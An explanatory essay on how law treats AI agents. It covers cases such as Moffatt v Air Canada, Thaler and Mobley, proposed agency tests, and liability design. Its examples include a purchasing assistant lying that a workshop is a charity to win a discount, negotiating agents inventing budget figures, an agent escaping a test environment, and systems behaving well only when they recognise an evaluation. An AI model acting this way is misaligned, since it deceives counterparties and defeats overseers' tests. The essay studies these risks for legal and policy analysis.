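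The majority also counted what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract formed, and this part of the judgment is easier to apply. Suppose the supplier's sales manager notices that customers' assistants keep ordering an obsolete seal by mistake, and leaves the misleading listing up to keep the sales. On the majority's reasoning, the manager's knowledge should count against the supplier, regardless of how the supplier's software works. If no person on the supplier's side knew or should have known about the mistake, the workshop would probably have to keep its seals.

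### Whose statement it was

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline came close to arguing that software should be responsible for its own actions. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website on the day their grandmother died, and a chatbot told them they could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

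Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

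Air Canada's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that principals are generally bound by misrepresentations their agents make within the scope of their authority, so the airline would have been no better off if a human clerk had given the same advice.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require an intent to mislead. Rivers needed to find only that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, and that Moffatt had lost money as a result. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which interest and fees raised to $812.02. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply readily to the workshop. If the assistant carelessly assures a customer that a repaired pump is safe for drinking water, that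 assurance is treated as the workshop's own.

### Who owns what it wrote

Under copyright law, a person who uses software to generate a work doesn't automatically count as its author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture generated by the Creativity Machine, a system he had built. He listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) because the Copyright Act requires a human author.

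The court based this conclusion on the Copyright Act as a whole. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so the author must be able to own property. It generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and certain rights pass to a surviving spouse or children. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and the court wrote, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything."

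That sentence is the closest any of these courts came to ruling on whether software can act. It carries little weight as a finding about AI because the judges heard no evidence on the point and didn't rest the decision on it alone. They stressed that no single provision sets a necessary condition for authorship, noting that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even though the law barred them from owning property. They also cited an earlier ruling that an animal can't be an author. On most views animals can act, so passing a test of agency wouldn't have made the Creativity Machine an author.

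Thaler also argued that the machine was like an employee. The Act treats an employer as the author of an employee's work, but the judges answered that this applies only if a human created the work. They didn't decide whether making and using the machine made Thaler himself the author, because he had given up that argument. They also didn't rule on future machines as intelligent as the android Data in *Star Trek*, and left that question to Congress and the Copyright Office.

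The court denied a rehearing, and on March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The justices could still take up the question in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

The next dispute is about how much a person must contribute to count as an author. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and he claims to be its author. The Copyright Office replied that human authors may claim only what they contributed, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that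 in July 2026 Allen was still asking a federal court to overturn the Office's refusal to register the picture.

So if the workshop were American and its assistant wrote a comparison of pump seals with no creative human input, a rival could probably copy the text freely, because it would have no legal author. The text would still count as the workshop's statement, so the workshop would be responsible for any careless falsehood in it.

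### Who counts as an agent in law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) reserves the legal role of "agent" for persons and treats a computer program as only an instrument of whoever uses it.

If courts treated the assistant as a legal agent, its state of mind would matter. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority only if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. A clerk who had written "only part 4471 fits" and then ordered something else could hardly have believed that the workshop wanted this. The clerk would have lacked actual authority, and the supplier would have to argue that the workshop had made the clerk appear to have it. With software, the court can skip the inquiry into what the agent believed. Gervais and Nay say the relevant question is whether the workshop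 outwardly showed an intention to let the system make this type of deal.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, and alleges that the tools unlawfully rejected him. American anti-discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent of its customers, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains. The alleged agent is the company, though the case is sometimes mistaken for a ruling that software can be an agent. The ruling let the claim proceed without deciding whether anyone had discriminated.

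The software's function still mattered to the result. The court reasoned that employers had handed Workday a function that was traditionally theirs. Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes this function as deciding which candidates to move forward. Mobley supported this reasoning by alleging that several rejections arrived in the middle of the night. Many software vendors, presumably including a firm that only sold the employer a spreadsheet, would not count as agents, because employers have delegated no such function to them.

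The court also refused to distinguish "software decisionmakers" from human ones, warning in a passage quoted by Workforce Bulletin that doing so could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws". If the law made that distinction, an employer could hand a discriminatory task to another company's software, and that company could escape liability. The court used "decisionmaker" for anything that performs the sorting, so the term would cover a script that rejected every applicant over forty, even though such a script would fail almost any philosopher's test of agency.

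### Who pays for harm

If the order is binding and the supplier accepts no returns, the workshop bears the £540 loss unless its contract with the assistant's provider allocates the loss differently. Liability for injuries is more complicated. Suppose the assistant later orders a seal that can't withstand the pump's pressure, and the seal bursts and scalds a visiting customer.

Gabison and Xian (2025) describe the options under American law in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. If the assistant is a product, the customer can generally claim against anyone in its supply chain for a defect, often without proving carelessness. If it is a service, the customer must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Software has features of both. The workshop could also be liable for negligent selection if it chose the assistant without sensible checks, or for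 negligent supervision if it failed to monitor what the assistant bought. Both claims concern the workshop's own fault, so the customer would need to show what the workshop did and what it should have expected of the assistant, but not that the assistant acted.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits at work. Software has no legal duties to breach, so the doctrine applies to AI only by analogy. Gabison and Xian report a long-standing argument that makers should bear strict liability for AI failures. They connect this argument with the weaknesses of current models, such as answers that change when someone rewords the question. They think these weaknesses prevent a model from truly consenting to act for anyone.

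Even if a system's weakness as an agent strengthens the case against its maker, a defendant in California can't escape liability just by showing that the system is a strong agent. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that others share the fault. If the scalded customer sued there, the assistant's developer could present evidence that nobody could have predicted the purchase, but could not use it to argue that the assistant, rather than the developer, should answer for the harm.

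The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive reaches a similar result by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to update their national laws, while the old rules still cover earlier products. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects whether it is defective, so a manufacturer can't disclaim responsibility for such learning.

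The Directive would cover the customer's burns if a defect in the assistant caused them. It wouldn't cover the £540, which is a purely financial loss, or damage to a pump that the workshop uses only for business. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so each country's law still governs claims based on carelessness.

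Without new legislation, American courts have begun to treat some AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the company behind the chatbots he had been talking to. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. Courts had traditionally regarded software as information or a service. Gervais and Nay observe that recent decisions increasingly treat that view as incomplete, though they don't reject it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict or appellate ruling.

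A regulator can't fine software. If an AI agent escaped a company's test environment and hacked into another system, its behavior might resemble the adaptive goal pursuit that testers look for, but any penalty would fall on the company.

### When nobody had the guilty mind

Some rules depend on what someone knew or intended, such as the rule on mistake in *Quoine* and liability for deceit. The most important are in criminal law, because punishment normally requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act.

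Suppose the workshop's owner tells the assistant to get the lowest price it can. The assistant tells a supplier by email that the workshop is a registered charity, and gets 20% off. Its notes include the line "not a charity, but saying so gets the discount". The owner never reads the email or the notes. If a clerk had written both, a prosecutor could easily make a case for fraud against the clerk.

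The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, ranks guilty states of mind in four levels. The table shows how each level applies to the owner.

| Level | What it requires | Did the owner have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the supplier to be deceived | No, the owner wanted cheap seals |
| Knowledge | Being aware that the assistant was deceiving the supplier | No |
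| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of this | Yes, if the owner had caught the assistant lying before and changed nothing |
| Negligence | Missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Perhaps |

If the offence requires purpose or knowledge, the owner hasn't committed it. The developer knew nothing of the supplier. The assistant's notes look like knowledge, but the law can't convict a program. Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines whose learned behaviour nobody could trace to a human intention.

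Courts can convict a company of a crime even when no individual is guilty of it. They attribute to the company what its staff did and knew, and sometimes combine what several employees knew separately. This method depends on what people knew, and in the charity case nobody had the relevant knowledge. To apply it, a court would have to be willing to treat the assistant's notes as something the workshop knew.

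Gervais and Nay focus on recklessness and on the decision to use the system. They would not attribute guilt to the software, since they think punishment makes sense only for something that people can meaningfully blame. Their evidence comes from two experiments. In the first, AI agents had to finish a task while their tools kept failing. In fifty trials, none switched to a different goal, although some gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times and invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that such results make it harder for anyone who deploys these systems to claim that the behaviour surprised them.

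This gives tests of goal-directedness an indirect use in present law. A test report showing that the assistant pursues low prices persistently and lies to get them would be evidence about the *owner's* state of mind, if the owner had read it. A published experiment on other systems is much weaker evidence, because recklessness depends on the risk the owner was actually aware of. An owner who never tests the assistant is therefore harder to prove reckless than one who tests it and reads the results. Courts can partly correct for this by refusing to reward deliberate ignorance. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal equated shutting one's eyes to the obvious with actual knowledge, though that was a rule of contract law, not criminal law.

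The gap is widest when the owner has been careful. Suppose the owner tests the assistant on two hundred purchases, finds no lies, tells it to be honest and checks a sample of its emails every week, but the assistant still sends the charity email. The supplier may be able to recover the discount, because the false statement counts as the workshop's. But the owner had none of the four states of mind, so nobody has committed a crime unless the offence is one of the few that require no guilty mind.

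## Should a test of agency affect liability and oversight?

When a careful owner's purchasing assistant lies to a supplier, as in the charity case, a court may find nobody guilty of fraud under present law. Several scholars would give legal weight to how purposefully a system behaves. If a system scored high on a test, the company behind it might have to supervise it more closely, or a court might treat the system's lie as deliberate when deciding what the company owes. A more radical rule would shift blame from the company to the software if the score were high. Other scholars think courts and regulators can manage without such a test.

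### A score for intentional behaviour

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the Functional Intentionality Test (FIT). Evaluators watch what a system does in planning exercises, long tasks with tools, and tasks that they deliberately disrupt, then score it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions. The test does not try to establish whether the system has a mind.

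| Dimension | What evaluators look for | Example from the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (P) | A stable objective | It keeps looking for seals that fit |
| Foresight (F) | Anticipation of later consequences | It checks the returns policy before ordering |
| Volition (V) | Steps that nobody prompted | It compares couriers without being told to |
| Temporal commitment (T) | A plan that survives time and interruption | It resumes the order after a website fails |
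| Coherence (C) | Means that fit ends across steps and explanations | It orders the part that its own note names |

The overall score is the plain average:

FIT = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

An average below 1 puts a system at level 0, 1 to just under 2 at level 1, 2 to just under 3 at level 2, 3 to just under 3.6 at level 3, and 3.6 or more at level 4. Oversight should increase with the level. Ordinary monitoring is enough at the bottom of the scale, while a system in the middle might need approval checkpoints and detailed logs. Near the top, in fields such as health care and finance, a person might have to approve every high-impact action. Chiappetta and Mahari advise developers not to build for the highest levels by default.

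Suppose a system scores 4 on purpose, foresight, volition and temporal commitment, but 0 on coherence. Its average is

(4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 5 = 3.2

which puts it at level 3. The formula therefore doesn't treat coherence as necessary for a high level of "functional intentionality". A score of 0 might still leave some single means-end links intact, since this dimension covers whole sequences of steps. But a system with no fit between means and ends at all would get the same 0, and on the capacity thesis it would not be an agent.

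This may not matter for deciding how closely to supervise a system. The assistant that negotiated a discount every Monday and forfeited it every Wednesday was persistent and acted on its own initiative, and it needed supervision partly because its steps didn't fit together. If anything, it is odd that incoherence lowers its score. But the average is unsuitable as evidence of intent. Evaluators could fix this by requiring a minimum coherence score before a system can reach level 3.

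Some bad design choices also lower a system's average, and with it the system's level. A system that scores 3 on everything is at level 3. If its developer limits how far ahead it plans and its foresight score drops to 1, its average falls to 2.6 and it moves to level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari list shallower planning among the ways to lower a score, but an assistant that no longer checks the returns policy is not obviously safer. They do recommend looking at the separate dimensions and restricting long-running or self-initiated work when a system has little foresight, but a regulator who used only the level would not see the low foresight score.

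Small disagreements between evaluators matter too, because one point on one dimension changes the average by 0.2. Chiappetta and Mahari's example, an imaginary system that drafts contracts for a lawyer, scores about 3.0, so losing one point would move it from level 3 to level 2. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the test, the thresholds are provisional, it is unclear how reliable human scoring is, and systems might imitate the right behaviour during an evaluation. Stanford Law School's project description, *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)*, nevertheless suggests that scores could trigger "heightened scrutiny or liability". In its present state, the test might help a company decide where to put an approval step, but it is too uncertain to decide a lawsuit.

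### What fifty failed sabotages show

Gervais and Nay offer experiments rather than a scoring formula. In one, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system while its tools kept failing. Software was missing, files were locked, another program was using the connection the service needed, and the service's settings became corrupted partway through. The order and severity of the failures varied at random over fifty trials. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all four problems occurred together than when the problems were mild, apparently because it then abandoned its approach entirely, for example by switching programming languages. In some trials, the agent wrote complete code that the broken environment couldn't run.

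These results are good evidence of recovery from obstacles, but no change of goal in fifty trials does not mean never. If the agent changes its goal with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no change in fifty is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

An assistant that placed 500 orders a year could abandon its goal in about 29 of them and still be consistent with the experiment's results. The trials also varied the obstacles but not whether anyone still wanted the web service, so an agent that built such services out of habit would also have shown no change of goal. An experimenter could test for this by announcing halfway through that the project was cancelled and seeing whether the agent stopped.

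In the experiment on negotiating a software licence, one agent had to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the other had to raise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a template or a playbook. All hundred negotiations ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds. Gervais and Nay treat the agents' invented budget limits and costs as strategic deception. They may be right, but the instructions gave the buyer no budget, and a model asked to play a buyer might invent one as part of the role. The agents' written reasoning could help show whether they meant the figures to mislead.

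Gervais and Nay say that their experiments took place in controlled settings, tested only some aspects of autonomy, and don't establish moral agency or consciousness. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. They see this as another example of how far AI conduct can move from human direction. Claude Code's role is also a reason for people to check the classifications independently, since the main result depends on distinguishing agents that gave up from agents that changed their goals.

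Norm Ai also has a commercial interest in this research, since it says it is building legal infrastructure for an economy run largely by AI agents. Its *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* presents work with Gervais on the same question and reports "intentionality scores" from experts, which rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If the scale ends at 10, a small chatbot from 2024 was already most of the way up it, which leaves little room to distinguish that chatbot from systems that now work on tasks for hours.

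### Five factors for a court

Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh five factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- *Autonomy and initiative*: how far the system's conduct goes beyond what people told it to do.
- *Goal persistence*: whether it keeps to an objective and adapts when something gets in the way.
- *Inducement of reliance*: whether its design leads people to trust it or become attached to it.
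- *Opacity*: whether anyone can reconstruct why it did what it did.
- *Deployment context*: whether it works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people.

Of the factors, only autonomy and persistence describe anything like agency. A fairly incoherent chatbot that lonely teenagers trust might therefore count as intentional more readily than a very coherent purchasing assistant. That may be the right result if the aim is to protect people, but "intentional" then labels conduct that someone should answer for, which is roughly how Gervais and Nay understand legal intent in general. They give the factors no weights or thresholds, and accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal case.

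In the charity case, a court could use the factors to treat the false email as a deliberate lie and hold the workshop liable for deceit, even though the owner knew nothing about it. The software itself would not be liable. Gervais and Nay think this would stop companies and users from using the system's autonomy as an excuse.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also use a system's conduct to judge whether the people behind it are liable, but they pay more attention to how those people built it. They treat the system's goal-directedness as evidence of its makers' intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. If a developer rewarded a model specifically for getting around copyright protections, a court could infer that the developer intended infringement. A vaguer objective, such as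 keeping users engaged whatever the consequences, might point only to recklessness or negligence. If the system's logs contained warnings of the harm, the developer would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

This uses evidence about goals better than a general score does, because it connects a particular goal to a particular human choice. It is weakest when training produces a goal nobody chose. If the assistant learned to lie because lies happened to earn reward, its continued lying is little evidence of what the developer wanted. Developers might also respond by keeping fewer logs, so they would need a separate duty to record what the system predicted and did.

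### Turning agency down

Boddy and Joseph propose a way for regulators to limit agency directly. They would look inside a language model for the patterns of activity that correspond to their three dimensions of agency (rigid preferences, independent operation and goal persistence). Developers could then strengthen or weaken each pattern with an "agency slider".

To build the slider for persistence, researchers would train one probe to read persistence from the model's internal numbers, and another to find the direction in which those numbers should move to change it. While the model runs, software would apply

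*h* ← *h* + α*v*

where *h* is the model's internal state at some layer, *v* is the direction and α is how far to push. The software would keep adjusting α until the reading reached a target between −1 and 1. The idea builds on work by Yida Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change what a chatbot had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social status.

With measurements of a system's agency, regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems above a fixed ceiling. Boddy and Joseph suggest, for instance, that a system in critical infrastructure should have flexible preferences and little independence but high persistence, for reliability. Insurers could also charge more for systems with more agency.

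They report no experiments, and the step from Chen's work to theirs is large. A model's guess about a user's age is a piece of information, whereas persistence is a disposition that appears over many steps and may not be located in any one part of the model. In the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, changing the model's internal map at one layer didn't change its moves. The software might also bring the reading down to its target without changing the model's behaviour, so a regulator would have to test behaviour anyway.

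Boddy and Joseph argue that their approach is harder for a deceptive system to evade than output monitoring, because they work on the system's internal states. That would be an advantage if the states they measure proved to control behaviour. Even then, reducing agency would not always reduce risk. For example, an assistant with its persistence turned down might pay for the seals but stop before arranging delivery.

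### Rules that need no test

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that present AI systems don't have intentions as people do. If liability required an intention, companies could escape it by using software. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose two approaches that lawyers already apply to people. A court can ascribe an intention to a system by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or the court can apply an objective standard and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the system took reasonable care, whatever anyone intended.

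Ayres and Balkin argue mainly from the law's reasons for sometimes considering a person's actual state of mind. American law, for example, makes it hard for public figures to win defamation cases because people who feared liability for every honest mistake would keep quiet. Software doesn't fear being sued, so this reason for leniency doesn't apply to it. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such output, rather than whether the model was malicious.

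The argument for a duty of care doesn't depend on the premise that AI systems lack intentions. Even if the purchasing assistant had intentions, a supplier would still need protection from its lies, and a duty of care on the people behind it would still provide some protection. A court could therefore decide the case without settling whether the assistant has intentions.

However, the two devices can give different results. Ayres and Balkin hold that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent. If a clerk had sent the charity email to get the workshop a discount, the workshop would normally be liable for the clerk's deceit, however careful its owner had been. Under a standard of reasonable care alone, a careful owner might not be liable when the assistant sends the same email. To treat the two cases equally, a court would have to ascribe the intention to deceive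 to the assistant and then hold the workshop liable. So the objective standard isn't always enough, but a court can ascribe intention without measuring the assistant's agency.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, reach a similar position from a different problem. When a person and an AI system revise a report together many times, it may become impossible to say who contributed what. Any rule that depends on separating their contributions then either fails or requires a test that nobody could apply to ordinary work. They propose "functional equivalence", which means that if reasonable record-keeping can't establish who did what, the law should treat human and AI contributions alike when it allocates rights and responsibility. The person who directed the work would own the copyright. For injuries, they favour making businesses pay without proof of fault, or industry-specific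 schemes that compensate victims automatically.

This is a rule of convenience, and they say explicitly that it doesn't imply that people and machines are morally equal. It would give the workshop the copyright in its assistant's comparison of pump seals, provided someone there had directed the work and the contributions were inseparable. It would also let an injured customer recover without showing which person or program caused the mistake. The drawback is that a careful business may pay as much as a careless one for the same accident, although both still benefit from having fewer accidents.

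### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose placing legal duties on AI systems themselves. They use the term "legal actor" for anything that has legal duties and whose actions the law treats as its own. A legal actor need not be a legal person, because rights and duties don't have to go together. A young child has many rights but few duties, and O'Keefe and colleagues see no logical obstacle to an entity having many duties but few rights.

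The argument concerns future AI systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such a system could read a statute, work out whether a planned step would break it, and choose another step. A knife can't do this, so we blame only the person who stabs someone with it. But if a knife could recognise that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so.

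Instrumental rationality matters more in O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal than in the others, because they suggest that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to take steps that further an end and avoid steps that would frustrate it. A system without that capacity couldn't adjust its plans to avoid what the law prohibits. A tester could check for the capacity by changing only the law. The assistant might need a sealant that is legal to import in one version of a purchase and illegal in another, with the same price and delivery time in both. If it finds another sealant only when the import is illegal, its plan depends on the law.

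But following the law in this way is a narrower ability than agency, and giving software a legal duty leaves open who is liable when it breaches that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users should have to ensure that their systems obey the law, especially in settings such as government, where officials' legal immunities often make it hard to sue afterwards. The system's duty sets the standard, but its developers and users remain accountable. They deny that this deflects blame, and argue that leaving systems without legal duties would be worse, because companies could then use them to replace employees, who must obey the law.

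The only clear historical precedent they find for beings with duties but no rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They leave open whether AI systems might one day have interests that deserve protection, and note that once such systems become important, people may be strongly tempted to grant them rights.

### The case for and against personhood

*Operational Agency* also collects the main arguments for and against making AI systems full legal persons. Supporters think personhood could fill gaps in accountability. Under one proposal, the system would be like a limited company, with compulsory insurance to compensate victims, and its makers would be liable only for egregious conduct. Others point out that legislators could grant AI systems only some of the rights and duties of a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic person" for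 the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission didn't adopt the idea.

Critics reply that such a person would shield the people behind it from liability. It couldn't go to prison, and it might own almost nothing. Suppose a burst seal causes £50,000 of injuries and the purchasing assistant, now a legal person, has £1,000. If the customer can sue only the assistant, they recover 2% of their loss. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, but a legislature could just as well require the assistant's provider to buy it. The insurance would then pay the customer whether or not the assistant was a legal person.

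A test of agency has little bearing on this debate. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, distinguishes three grounds for granting legal personhood: that something is sentient or has moral standing, that recognising it would be useful, and that it behaves enough like an agent. Coherence tests are relevant mainly to the third. In practice, usefulness has often been enough. New Zealand, for example, made the Whanganui River a legal person, although the river doesn't choose means to achieve ends. Baeyaert would allow limited recognition of AI systems in some settings, but only if people kept ultimate liability.

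Rivers and companies have human officeholders to act for them, which an AI system might lack. According to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have operated through people whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable person in charge. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with AI agents. That seems right, since declaring the assistant a person would not supply an officeholder. Requiring a named person to be responsible for every deployed system would supply one, and the requirement would work equally well for a system that failed every test of agency.

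### What companies would build for

The main practical objection to giving a test legal force is that companies would design their systems to get whichever result had the legal consequences they preferred.

Suppose a company's purchasing assistants cause £1 million of harm a year, and the company has to pay for all of it. A safeguard that costs £300,000 a year would halve the harm. The company buys the safeguard because it saves £500,000 a year in claims, reducing the company's total yearly cost from £1 million to £800,000.

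Now suppose passing a test of agency moves three quarters of the liability to the assistants, which have no money. Without the safeguard, the company's share of the harm is only £250,000, and the safeguard would reduce that by £125,000. So the company drops the safeguard, the harm returns to £1 million, and the injured people bear £750,000 of it. The company is £550,000 a year better off, so it would pay almost that much to have the assistants pass the test.

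Suppose instead that passing the test does not change the company's liability but requires £100,000 of extra supervision a year. The company still buys the safeguard. It would now prefer its assistants to fail, but this would save it at most £100,000 a year, and less if the supervision would have prevented claims. If the supervision prevented more than £100,000 of claims a year, the company would want it anyway. In reality, many injured people never claim, so companies often pay for less than the full harm and would have more reason to avoid supervision than this example suggests.

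| What a pass does | Result the company wants | A cheap way to get it | Who suffers if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves blame to the software | Pass | Train the system on tasks like those in the test | Injured people, who lose a defendant with money |
| Adds supervision, with liability unchanged | Fail | Switch off the system's memory for the test, or divide its work among several models that each score low | The public, if the system needed supervision |
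| Permits use in a sensitive setting, with liability unchanged | Pass | Train the system to obey the law when it recognises a test | The public, until someone discovers the problem |

If a system wrongly passes a test of agency and the pass only adds supervision, the company wastes some money on watching a harmless system. If the pass shifts blame away from the company, someone with a serious injury may get no compensation. A test used to shift blame therefore needs to be much more accurate than one used to trigger oversight, and all the tests proposed so far are inaccurate or unproven. California already bars one form of blame-shifting, in which a company argues that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

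A company may design its AI assistant to fail a test of agency so that it avoids extra supervision. If it does this by making the assistant ask before spending money, the regulator has got what it wanted. But the easiest way to fail may be to make the assistant worse at planning or less coherent. Regulators could reduce this problem by tying the basic duties to what a system is allowed to do, such as how much it can spend without approval and how long it can run unsupervised. An inspector can check these permissions directly, and a company that cuts them usually makes its system safer. Regulators could then add duties for systems that score high on the test, without removing any for systems that score low.

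The tests would have to cover the system customers use, with its memory and tools switched on. Some should come without warning, since current models can often detect evaluations. Making tests compulsory would also remove the legal advantage owners can now gain by not testing.

None of this would lead to a criminal conviction in the charity case. If everyone involved took proper care, it is hard to see whom the state should punish. Gervais and Nay suggest new offences for people who knowingly expose others to serious danger by deploying an AI system, even if no harm follows, but the careful owner wouldn't have committed one. A regulator could still require approval for emails that claim a discount.
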